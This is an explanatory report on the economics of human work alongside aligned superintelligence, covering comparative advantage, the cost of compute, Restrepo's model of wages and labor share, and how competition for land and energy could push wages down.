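# What human economic roles could persist alongside aligned superintelligence

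## What would it mean for human work to persist alongside superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at every economically useful task, including physical work, which it does through robots. Aligned AI reliably does what people want. Earlier machines took over only some tasks, so displaced workers could move, often painfully, to others. Superintelligence would leave no task at which people are better. People might still have jobs, though, and over the past few years economists have begun to work out what those jobs might be and how much they would pay.

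Most of these economists use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do all economically valuable work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, and points out that this knowledge doesn't make it sensible to automate everything. Laundry-folding robots already exist, but people still fold nearly all the laundry because human labor is cheaper.

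The AI systems of late 2026 are well short of doing everything. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 percent of US workers use AI for their job at least once a month. Workers used generative AI for 6.3 percent of US working hours in May, according to a national tracker described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that when the research group Epoch AI gave leading models its own staff's regular tasks, the best model met 65 percent of the requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest leaders, and none reached the standard for employees. But progress is fast. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) found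 that on a set of real freelance projects, the best AI equalled or beat a paid professional 15.8 percent of the time by the middle of 2026, up from 2.5 percent less than a year before.

Even enthusiasts credit today's AI with less than superintelligence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick judges Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" AGI, by which he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. The question of what human work persists concerns a later stage, when machines do all of this better than people and do it as people want. Nobody knows when that stage might come. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell for Forethought, cites a survey of AI researchers that put the median date for the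 full automation of labor soon after 2100, but the researchers answered before today's systems existed, and the date may well be too late.

Capital is anything people have made to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and software, and the income it brings in goes to its owner. Compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on, is a form of capital, and probably the most important one in a superintelligent economy. Even when compute is abundant, there can be too little for every use that someone would pay for. Each use therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the owner gives up. For example, an hour of a data center's time used for a shop's accounts can't also be used to design a drug. If the hour of drug design is worth ten thousand dollars and a bookkeeper will do the accounts for a hundred, the owner does better to leave the accounts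 to the bookkeeper, however slow she is.

### Four outcomes

Someone who asks whether human work will survive may have any of four outcomes in mind. The weakest is that people have tasks, meaning that there is something a person can do that somebody will pay for, even if it pays only a bowl of rice a day.

How much a task pays is a separate question from whether humans still do it. Pay is usually measured by the real wage, meaning what an hour's pay can buy. Real wages can rise while pay in dollars falls if prices fall faster, which cheap machine production might cause. The natural comparison is with what people earn now, but wages can also be compared with the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. People who earn less than that cannot live on their wages alone, even if they still have tasks to do.

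The labor share is the part of all income that people receive for their work, with the rest going to owners of capital, land or compute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 60 percent today. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026, presumably on a different measure. Pay doesn't necessarily fall when the labor share does. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled, the share drops to 45 percent by 2030, but the economy is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group then earn about what they would have earned without AI, since 45 percent of 132 is nearly 60 percent of 100, and all of the gain goes to owners.

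Trammell argues that labor's share of income matters even if pay holds up, because where nearly all income comes from ownership, a few owners may have most of the influence over the future, and inheritance counts for more. He adds that the share can be misleading because it is a total. It might stay well above zero only because a handful of star entertainers earn fortunes, while everyone else's wages shrink to almost nothing as a fraction of the economy.

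The remaining outcome is whether the work is meaningful, that is, worth doing apart from the money. Restrepo observes that work has given people recognition, a sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of all workers walked out today, the economy would collapse. After AGI, according to Restrepo, the same walkout would hardly change living standards, even if those workers had been earning more than anyone earns now.

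Work, adequate income and meaning can easily exist without one another. A person might work all day and still earn too little to buy food. A household with no work might live very well on shares in a data center or on government payments funded by taxes on data centers. Many people already find more meaning in unpaid activities than in paid work.

### A small invented economy

The real wage doesn't have to fall as the labor share vanishes, as a small example shows. This pair of measures causes the most confusion because a vanishing labor share seems to mean that workers are getting poorer.

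Imagine an island with 100 workers who produce one thing, a basket of goods that represents everything the islanders use. Each basket takes an hour of planning and an hour of manual work, so a worker makes four baskets in an eight-hour day. Capital is negligible, so the workers receive all 400 baskets produced each day. Each worker earns a daily wage of four baskets, and the labor share is 100 percent.

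Then machines arrive that do both jobs better than any islander. They use one unit of compute for an hour's worth of planning and three for an hour's worth of handiwork. A basket made entirely by machines therefore takes four units, so a unit of compute is worth a quarter of a basket. A worker saves an employer eight units, worth two baskets, by planning for eight hours, or 24 units, worth six baskets, by doing handiwork for the same time. Once there are enough machines to do all the planning and some of the handiwork, competition among employers raises the pay for handiwork to six baskets a day, and all the workers move into it. Their real wage has risen by half, even though the machines are better at both jobs.

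After that, the wage stays the same even as the islanders build more machines. Each new unit of compute adds a quarter of a basket to output.

| Compute (units per day) | Output (baskets per day) | Daily wage (baskets) | Total wages (baskets) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4 | 400 | 100% |
| 5,600 | 2,000 | 6 | 600 | 30% |
| 237,600 | 60,000 | 6 | 600 | 1% |
| 2,397,600 | 600,000 | 6 | 600 | 0.1% |

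No worker is poorer in the last row than in the first, but 99.9 percent of the island's output goes to whoever owns the machines. If the workers own them equally, everyone is very rich. If one family owns them, the 100 workers still live 50 percent better than their parents did, but the family's income is a thousand times theirs combined.

The island is a simplified version of Restrepo's model, which allows for any number of tasks and skills. In his model too, each worker's wage settles at or below the value of the compute needed to replace them. Total wages are at least as high as before AGI, but labor's share of income approaches zero as compute grows. Some workers can still earn less than before. For example, an islander who could plan but was not good at handiwork would see their daily wage fall from four baskets to two.

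For a sense of how small the share might get, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the computers in the economy might perform 10^54 in the very long run. At the higher figure, eight billion brains perform roughly 10^28, or about one part in 10^26 of the computers' total. The 10^54 estimate is speculative, but even if it is too high by many orders of magnitude, the share would still be tiny.

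Trammell illustrates the same distinction with Italy. Non-Italians collectively earn more than Italians because there are so many more of them, yet an Italian's pay is higher than it would be if Italy had nobody to trade with. Unlike Restrepo, Trammell thinks wages too could end up at zero, so the example shows only that wages can rise while labor's share of income falls.

### Why tasks might remain, and what could remove them

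On the island, people keep working because compute is scarce, which is one of several reasons to expect that some tasks will remain for humans. The economist Daniel Susskind sorts these reasons into three kinds of limits to automation. General equilibrium limits arise because, once wages and the price of machines have adjusted to each other, it is wasteful to leave people idle, so they do the tasks at which machines outperform them the least (their comparative advantage). Preference limits arise because buyers may value human involvement in itself, as chess fans do when they watch human champions whom any good program would beat. Moral limits come from the conviction that a human ought to perform certain tasks, such as sentencing a criminal, even where a machine would perform them better.

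Susskind's classification is a guide to where human work might remain, but it reveals very little about how much there would be or what it would pay. Two threats could also undermine the classification itself.

One is competition for scarce resources that people and machines both need. The island had only two scarce inputs, labor and compute. Adding land can change the outcome, because machines need sites and energy, people need food and housing, and a wage that buys more and more machine-made goods might still not cover the rent. Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall depends on workers being able to leave the AI economy. A group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce as people did before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much by staying. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other finite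 resources. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, though this is more plausible for energy than for land.

Changing tastes are the other threat, especially to the preference limits. People may insist on a human doctor only while human doctors are nearly as good as machines. Restrepo asks whether a parent would keep a sick child away from a vastly better machine because it lacked the human touch, and assumes that enough computing power can make up for any such lack. That is a strong assumption, because a patient mostly wants the result of a diagnosis, which is less true of someone attending a concert or playing a friendly chess match. Susskind raises the possibility that people will come to prefer some things because a machine made them. Moral convictions could also shift, at least among people who hold them partly for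 the sake of results.

### What the question leaves out

This report does not cover two large subjects. The first is misaligned AI. A superintelligence that did not do what people want could take their land or their lives, which would matter far more than its effect on wages.

The other is the disruption of jobs over the next several years. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sorts opinion into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor within about a decade, the patient expect a gradual change over several decades or longer, and the excited expect AI to create more openings for people than it removes. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and spread, and about how quickly new jobs will appear. Resolving these disagreements would not settle what happens once machines are better than people at the new jobs too. Even if the long run turns out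 well, the transition could be hard. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed in 2030.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, and expects AI to amplify what people can do more than it replaces them. Narayanan may well be right that the change won't be sudden, and a slow arrival would give people time to change jobs and perhaps to acquire some capital. But if machines eventually became better at everything, people's wages would still depend on what it cost to use machines in their place.

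## Does comparative advantage guarantee people work, and at what pay?

The oldest reason for expecting people to keep working comes from the theory of trade. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo argued that Portugal could gain by buying cloth from England even if Portugal could make the cloth with less labor, because Portuguese workers had an even greater advantage in making wine. Economists now apply the same reasoning to people and machines. By this reasoning, people would still have useful work to do even if machines were better at everything, but their pay would depend on further facts about the machines.

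### Designs and meals

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make one design or one meal. The AI's owner gives up 10 designs for each meal the AI cooks, whereas the person gives up only one. So both gain if the person cooks and trades meals to the owner at any rate between one and 10 designs per meal. At a rate of five, the person gets five designs for an hour of cooking, which would have taken five hours to make alone. The owner gives up five designs for the meal instead of 10.

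The price of a meal depends on how much AI there is. While AI is scarce, it may only make designs, and the price depends on how much people want meals. Once there is enough AI to do both jobs, a meal trades for exactly 10 designs. Nobody would pay more, because the AI can cook a meal by making 10 fewer designs. If the price were lower, the AI's owners would stop using it to cook and buy meals, which would push the price back up. The person then earns 10 designs an hour.

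The AI can then improve in different ways.

| What the AI can make in an hour | Price of a meal | Person's hourly pay | Pay as a share of what an hour of AI earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 designs or 100 meals | 10 designs | 10 designs | 1% |
| 10,000 designs or 1,000 meals | 10 designs | 10 designs | 0.1% |
| 1,000 designs or 1,000 meals | 1 design | 1 design | 0.1% |

The person's pay doesn't change if the AI becomes ten times better at everything, but the gain from trade disappears if the AI becomes ten times better only at cooking, because that is where its lead had been smallest. In the bottom row, both give up one design for each meal they cook, so neither has a comparative advantage and the person earns only what they could have made alone.

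Pay in this example can't fall below that level, since the person can cook their own dinner instead of trading. That assumes they still have ingredients and a kitchen after the AI's owners have bid for the land needed for both.

### A limit that binds only the machines

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. He starts with the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

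Smith imagines an amount of compute that could produce $1,000 of value by conducting a doctor's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 from the same appointment. The compute should therefore be used for engineering, and the human should see the patient, despite being five times worse at it.

This works as long as every unit of compute can do $2,000 of engineering. But the billionth engineering job is probably worth less than the first, and as compute grows, its owners will at some point have no more valuable use for additional compute than seeing patients. The human doctor, who does a fifth as much good per appointment, can then charge at most a fifth of what the compute costs, or $1 if the compute costs $5.

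Smith answers that compute won't get cheap in terms of opportunity cost. More AI makes society richer, and richer people demand more of everything AI can do, so Smith expects the opportunity cost of using AI for its least valuable jobs to keep rising without limit. Smith adds that if income per head reached $10 million, people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. They could afford it, but people don't usually pay $2,000 for something when a better version costs $5, unless they specifically want a human doctor.

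Smith republished the essay in 2026 with a complaint that readers had taken "possible" to mean "guaranteed". Smith explains that the argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. For the venture capitalist, the limit is time. For AI, it might be a shortage of compute, or laws restricting how much land and energy data centers may use, and Smith favors some such laws. A shortage of energy alone wouldn't be enough, because people need energy too. By a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Smith takes some comfort from this, reasoning that something specific to chips must be holding compute back.

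Josh Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, puts more weight on prices. An employer uses a person for a task when *w*/*L* is less than *c*/*A*, where *w* is the wage, *c* is the price of compute, and *L* and *A* are how much of the task a worker or a unit of compute can do. In other words, the employer uses a person when that is cheaper for the same work. If AI improves at everything, this condition might fail for every task at the going wage. But then demand for workers drops and demand for compute rises, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until the condition holds for some tasks. Hendrickson argues that running more AI agents doesn't get around this, because the extra agents also need compute and bid up its price.

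By the same condition, an employer will pay at most *c* times the largest value of *L*/*A* across all tasks. For the cook in the table's first row, that is a hundredth of the price of an hour of AI. So people can always find work if their wages are free to fall far enough, but Hendrickson admits that comparative advantage is little comfort if everyone lives at subsistence.

Hendrickson also expects new tasks to appear, partly because a bigger economy can divide work more finely and partly because cheap labor gives inventors a reason to find uses for it. New tasks could help workers, but superintelligent machines would be better at those too, and a new task would raise pay only if the machines' lead in it were smaller than their lead in anything people already do.

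### What copying does to the argument

Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, asks what the footballer Lionel Messi should do if he is also the world's fastest knitter. He should stick to football because there is only one of him. If anyone could run a copy of him for the price of the electricity, copies would fill football teams until an extra one hardly improved the game, and further copies would then knit. Ordinary knitters could charge no more for a day's work than the cost of running a copy for the few minutes it needed to do the same work.

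*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical study from Google DeepMind, builds this difference into a model of firms. Skilled people earn a premium because they are scarce, whereas firms can copy an AI's skills for the cost of compute. In one example, six programmers each earn 1.49, about six times the 0.25 they would get by staying out of the market, because buyers want far more than six people can produce. Copies of an AI cost 1 each to run, so if the AI were as able as the programmers, no firm would pay a programmer more than 1.

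Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* estimates that chipmakers can pack transistors only about 140 times more densely before each transistor is the width of an atom, and predicts that demand for compute will rise faster than its cost falls. This is a good reason to think compute will always be finite, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't show that compute will be expensive, since manufacturers can keep making more chips after they can no longer make them denser.

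Employing people also has overheads, which the simple example ignores. An AI that cooks 100 meals an hour spends 36 seconds on each, so a person who cooks one meal an hour saves it 36 seconds. If hiring the person, explaining the order and checking the food takes more than 36 seconds of the AI's time, the owner should turn the person away even if they offer to work for nothing. For an AI that cooks 1,000 meals an hour, the limit is 3.6 seconds. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* and the discussion beneath it, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) compares people in such an economy to a moody seven-year-old, whom a superintelligent chief executive would be unlikely to hire if another copy of itself cost less.

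Overheads are a bigger problem for people who work inside AI-run firms than for people who sell to one another. Human teams may even have an advantage over AI today. Imas and colleagues show that six programmers and six writers, each poor at the other's job, can together outperform an AI that is better than the average person. In their example, both groups earn 4.13 each by working together, nearly three times what the programmers earned without writers. AI agents still coordinate badly, failing at 41 to 87 percent of tasks in the multi-agent tests the study cites. But copies of one model could in principle share all their information, which no human team can do. If AI agents cooperated so well that bigger teams were always more productive, firms made up of AI could suddenly displace human firms.

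### Cheap machines or valuable work?

History offers some support for optimism. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that the least skilled workers' incomes rose over the past three centuries, even as population growth and better transport made them compete with many millions of more able people. Critics reply that an AI can undercut human workers if it costs less than keeping a person alive. The competitors in Tabarrok's example were people, who needed food and took about twenty years to raise.

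Byrnes thinks the two sides of this debate each apply a sound economic principle and ignore the other's. Tabarrok's side relies on the principle that the amount of work isn't fixed, so when more workers arrive, people find more for them to do and labor keeps its value. If that holds for AI too, the price of chips and robots will stay high, and people can make a living competing with them. The critics rely on the principle that manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them, which for AI would mean that the price of chips and robots falls until people can't earn enough to eat. Byrnes guesses, based on how much calculation a human brain does, that AI as capable as a person would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run at today's prices. At $0.10 an hour, a year of full-time work would be worth about $200.

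Both principles could hold only if demand for AI labor and its supply kept growing rapidly together, and Byrnes argues that the world economy would then grow by far more than 100 percent a year. That conflicts with a third piece of conventional wisdom, that economies don't grow nearly that fast. Byrnes thinks economists who accept all three contradict themselves. Byrnes would reject the third, but leaves open how high the price of AI would be during that growth.

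A wage of $0.10 an hour wouldn't necessarily leave people destitute, because competition would also bring the price of anything that used to take an hour of human work down to about $0.10. Housing and other things whose price depends on land would be exceptions. Working out when real wages would hold up requires a model.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. The amount of each kind that gets done is

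work done = hours of human labor + compute used ÷ α,

where α is how much compute it takes to do what a person does in an hour. Each kind of work has its own α. Because the terms simply add up, an hour of human work always counts in full, so the model leaves no room for overheads. AGI means that α is finite for everything, however large it may be for some kinds of work. Restrepo assumes too that compute grows without limit.

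The model then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if the amount of that work keeps increasing or the work becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo's examples include growing food, producing energy, science and national defense. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth.

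In the long run, machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage implies that people and machines should specialize. Suppose that designs and meals are both bottlenecks, and that AI only designs while people do all the cooking. As compute grows, the supply of designs grows but the number of meals stays the same, so an additional meal becomes worth more and more designs. Eventually it is worth enough that owners of compute use some of it to cook. Restrepo makes the same point in slides titled *We Wont Be Missed* by asking what good a world with an abundance of bread and no wine would be.

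This doesn't contradict Ricardo's theory, which predicts only that, with two countries and two goods, at least one country will specialize. When one country is much bigger than the other, the big one makes both goods and sets the rate at which they trade, as in the case where a meal trades for 10 designs.

People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they earn the value of the compute they save. For example, if an hour of human cooking saves a hundredth of an hour of AI time and an hour of designing saves only a thousandth, people cook, and their hourly pay is what that hundredth of an hour adds to output elsewhere. In general, each person does whichever work they can do that has the highest α, the amount of compute saved per hour of human work, and their hourly wage is α times the price of compute.

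Restrepo's model contradicts Smith's view of that price. Once engineers have worked out how to automate everything, α stops falling and the price of compute can only fall as compute accumulates, levelling off above zero. Smith is right that the opportunity cost of compute never vanishes, but in the model it doesn't rise without limit, so wages don't either.

Some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people, such as hotel staff or potters, but Restrepo shows that their wages wouldn't keep rising as the economy grew. If their wages ever exceeded the cost of the compute that could replace them, employers would replace them. People keep this work only because so many of them are available for it that it pays less than the compute would cost. The slides summarize this as stable employment without growing wages.

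The ceiling on wages is also why labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. The share can be no larger than

human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute),

where human compute is the amount of compute it would take to replace everyone's work. Suppose there are 10 billion people, and that replacing each takes 10^18 operations a second, the top of the range Restrepo cites for a human brain. That makes 10^28 in all. If machines perform 10^30 operations a second, labor's share is at most 10^28 ÷ (10^30 + 10^28), or about 1 percent.

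Restrepo puts today's machines at about 10^21, so compute would have to grow a billionfold to reach that level, which would take 30 years if it doubled every year. But the brain figure is only a stand-in for α. If machines could do a person's work with a thousandth as many operations, the share would drop to 1 percent with a thousandth as much compute, about 10^27.

### Would wages fall?

Restrepo's proof that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level compares what workers produce inside and outside a zone without AI. Suppose a representative one percent of the workforce moves into the zone. They produce one percent of the economy's pre-AGI output, which equals one percent of pre-AGI wages because the model has no other income before AGI. The AGI economy loses output equal to one percent of current total wages, because workers in a competitive market earn what they add to output. If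 the move increased total output, it would already have happened in a competitive economy. The output lost must therefore be at least as large as the output gained, so total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI.

Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if anything besides labor and compute is scarce. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a discussion between the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, Benzell objects that a powerful AI might need a scarce input such as wood first and leave people none to work with. Restrepo adds that even then, combined wages and rents would rise, which helps people who own land.

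Even without any shortage of land, the result is weaker than it looks, because it compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, a formal comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that people already work with a good deal of automation, and that going from there to full automation might well make them worse off.

The island from the previous section shows how. Its 100 workers each earned four baskets a day before the machines came and six afterward. Suppose instead that the machines can only plan at first. The workers all do handiwork for eight hours a day and together make 800 baskets. If there is more than enough compute for the planning, planning costs almost nothing, and each worker earns eight baskets. Then the machines learn handiwork too, and pay drops to six. Restrepo's result holds, since six is more than four, but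 each worker earns a quarter less than just before the machines learned handiwork.

In Restrepo's account of the transition, such drops happen when automation is limited by a lack of new AI methods. Workers earn a premium for jobs that machines can't yet do, and they lose it when a new method lets machines do those jobs. If compute is the limit instead, automation happens gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. Smith points to a similar result in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

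Past evidence is of limited use in predicting that last step. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. It also finds that labor's share is still above the level that would maximize wages in all 12 industrialized countries studied, so more automation should raise pay there. But if the share fell below that level, more automation would lower pay, and throughout 1954–2019 the economy couldn't run without people.

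Benzell gives a 71 percent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. Benzell also gives a better than 90 percent chance that labor's share will have fallen a long way by then, but less than a 10 percent chance that it will be near zero. Restrepo's results describe the economy in the very long run, which may take more than a century to reach.

### Can enough compute replace the human touch?

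Wages have a ceiling only because Restrepo assumes that α is finite, even for work that seems to need a person. If making up for a therapist's empathy took an enormous amount of compute, α would be very high but still finite, and human therapists would keep their jobs for a long time at good pay.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because spectators value human struggle and achievement, which a faster machine doesn't provide. If they are right, α is infinite for this kind of work, and the cost of compute doesn't limit what an athlete can earn.

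That removes the ceiling, but the wage still depends on how much people want to spend on watching athletes as they get richer. In the slides, Restrepo argues that human sport and art have to compete with entertainment made by AI, so they are unlikely to be bottlenecks. Even if everyone came to see an art form as infinitely valuable, Restrepo adds, only a few people would earn growing wages from it. This seems right for stars, whom millions can watch at once, but less obviously right for work one person does for another, such as teaching or care.

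Benzell's example of work no machine can do is a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son give five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin thinks a virtual kohen is easy to imagine. Even if Benzell is right that the kohen must be human, the fee stays at five coins however rich the parents become. Unless silver rises in value as fast as the economy grows, the kohen's share of total income goes to zero, along with other workers' shares. Labor would keep a noticeable share only if people's spending on human work grew about as fast as their incomes.

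### What if compute stops growing?

Restrepo's other large assumption is that compute grows forever. Thompson and colleagues doubt this. The price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Those figures are old, and the specialized chips that AI runs on kept improving for longer. But those chips eventually face the same physical limits, after which more compute would require proportionally more spending.

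The management scholar Marc Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, examines what happens if physical work is much harder to automate than thinking. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find difficult, such as mathematics, are easy to automate, while tasks people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, are hard to automate. Bara considers an economy in which thinking and physical work each account for half the value of output. If some essential physical work is impossible to automate, people keep receiving half of all income however much compute there is.

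That challenges Restrepo, but it amounts to denying that AGI will ever arrive. Superintelligence by definition outperforms people at physical work too, so α may be huge but can't be infinite. Bara also works through this case, assuming that replacing an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking, and that compute grows by 22 percent a year. Machines take over the thinking after about 12 years, when labor's share is one half. They begin on the physical work after about 92 years.

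Bara puts the share at zero by year 100. With the same numbers, Restrepo's formula gives a slower decline, to about 17 percent in year 100 and 1 percent around year 115. These dates shouldn't be taken seriously, partly because Bara assumes a workforce of only half a million people. With 3.5 billion workers, machines would start on the physical work about 44 years later, around year 136. If compute also doubled every year, they would start after only 39 years. The example does show that a large gap between thinking and physical work could leave people with a substantial share of income for decades, even if that share ends up near zero.

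A permanent ceiling on compute would be better for workers, because labor's share would stop falling at the level Restrepo's formula gives for the maximum amount of compute. That level might still be low. With 10 billion people and a ceiling of 10^30 operations a second, it is the same 1 percent as before. The most likely causes of a ceiling are shortages of energy, materials and space for data centers, all of which people need for other things.

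## Could competition for land and energy push wages below the cost of living?

A shortage of chips keeps wages up because it limits only machines, but people also need land and energy. If the owners of machines can outbid everyone else for land and energy, people might have plenty of work and still not earn enough to live on.

### A hundred plots

Economists call an input that nobody can make much more of, such as land, a fixed factor. A standard formula for an economy with a fixed factor is

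output = T^0.3 × N^0.7,

where T is the amount of land and N is the number of effective workers, human and machine. A machine that does the work of three people counts as three. In a competitive market, these exponents give landowners 30 percent of all income, and the other 70 percent goes to workers and to the owners of machines.

Suppose 100 people work 100 plots and produce 100 baskets of goods a day. Then machines are added that do the work of another 9,900 people. The supply of labor, human and machine, is now a hundred times larger, but the amount of land is the same.

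| | Output (baskets per day) | Daily wage (baskets) | Daily rent per plot (baskets) | Plots a wage would rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 100 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| With machines | 2,512 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 0.023 |
| With machines and technology that quadruples output | 10,048 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.023 |

The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is 0.7 × (T/N)^0.3. When N rises a hundredfold, the wage falls to about 25 percent of its old level, because each worker has a hundredth as much land to work with. Total rent rises about 25-fold. Technology that raises output fourfold brings the wage back to where it started.

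However, the same technology also quadruples rents, so a day's wage still pays for only a hundredth as much land as it used to. Whether that matters depends on what the technology improves. If farmers can grow four times as much on each plot, food is affordable again. But better data centers don't raise crop yields, and a house still takes up about as much land as before.

People who own land would fare much better. If each of the 100 people owned one plot, their daily income would rise from 1.0 to 7.7 baskets, even though their wage had fallen by three quarters. With the better technology, it would rise to about 31. Owning 7 percent of a plot would be enough to make up for the lower wage. Landowners can also keep farming as before instead of renting out their land for machines to use. Restrepo's no-loss result depends on this option, which landless workers wouldn't have.

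### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a similar formula with capital as a third input. Barnett thinks ordinary capital may be the scarce input in the short run. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railroad network would be a huge project. AI workers might multiply much faster than the factories and roads that make workers productive, and wages would then fall. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, so Barnett thinks wages might hold steady or rise for many years.

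Barnett doesn't expect this to last, because technology can't improve forever. Even at 1 percent growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding workers to a fixed amount of land lowers what each of them produces. This was normal before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept most people close to subsistence.

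In those days wages had a floor. If they fell too low, people died, workers became scarce, and wages recovered. Machines remove that floor because it is profitable to keep adding them as long as they cover their running costs. If a machine costs less to run than a person costs to feed, wages can settle below what a person needs to survive.

Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below the cost of living is about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These estimates also allow for customers who prefer humans and laws that protect workers. Even if wages fall that low, Barnett expects most people to live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

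Adding capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era because the machines still needed people. A power loom replaced weavers, but somebody had to run it. One objection to this argument is that AI is also a kind of capital and so should raise wages too, but superintelligent machines could run themselves.

The formula doesn't require buyers to be workers. The owners of land and machines would have plenty of money, and they could spend it on themselves or on more machines. This answers another objection, that an economy can't keep producing if nobody can afford to buy anything.

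The critics' stronger objection is that a civilization near the physical limits of technology would be so rich that nobody would need a wage. Barnett largely agrees, provided that everyone gets some of the wealth. This objection also does not affect the 2045 estimate, which depends on a shortage of capital rather than on the end of invention.

### How strong is the squeeze?

In a post on wages under full automation, Trammell describes two conditions that together reliably make wages fall. The first is that doubling both people and machines less than doubles output, typically because land and other natural resources don't double too. The second is that machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people.

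If the first condition doesn't hold, wages don't have to fall even if a robot can do your job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. That kilowatt-hour now produces a lot of valuable goods, so the owners of the power plant get rich, but you still produce as much as before. If the second doesn't hold, people and machines still make each other somewhat more productive. This pushes wages up, and may do so by more than the shortage of land pushes them down.

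Barnett commented that these were almost exactly the conditions in his own article. If he and Trammell disagree, it is about how likely the conditions are. Barnett finds them fairly plausible in the long run. Trammell notes that natural resources account for only a small share of income today, and concludes that competition for them puts little downward pressure on wages unless the economy changes a great deal.

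How far wages fall depends heavily on that share. If land receives 30 percent of income, as in the example above, the number of effective workers has to rise about 2,000-fold to cut wages to a tenth. If land receives 10 percent, it has to rise ten billion-fold. The formula assumes that land's share stays constant. If machines can't operate with less land, its share will grow as land gets scarcer, and wages will fall faster. Today's small share is therefore a poor guide to wages after a thousandfold increase in the economy, though it is a good guide for the next doubling.

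Trammell said he might be more pessimistic than Barnett, because competition for capital could lower wages even without a shortage of land. People are productive partly because of their tools. If capital earns much more in fully automated factories, investors will put it there instead of into tractors and offices for human workers. In a simple version of Trammell's model, where capital receives a third of the income from work that people do with tools, wages halve when the automated factories become four times as productive.

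### A collapse before the last task

Wages could also fall suddenly before machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model machines taking over tasks in order of how much computing they require, starting with the least. At first this raises wages, because machines make the economy richer and people are scarce in the tasks that only they can do. But as those tasks dwindle, some workers eventually have to take jobs that machines can do equally well, and competition pushes everyone's pay down to what a machine earns.

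In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labor. Wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent, reaching bottom when people are still essential for 9 percent of tasks. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three.

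Adding a fixed factor makes workers worse off. Korinek and Suh also model an economy that resembles the last century's, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Wages rise forever in this economy without a fixed factor, but if one receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital. This happens because the fixed factor lowers the return on new capital until people stop adding to it, and labor needed the capital stock to keep growing in order to stay scarce.

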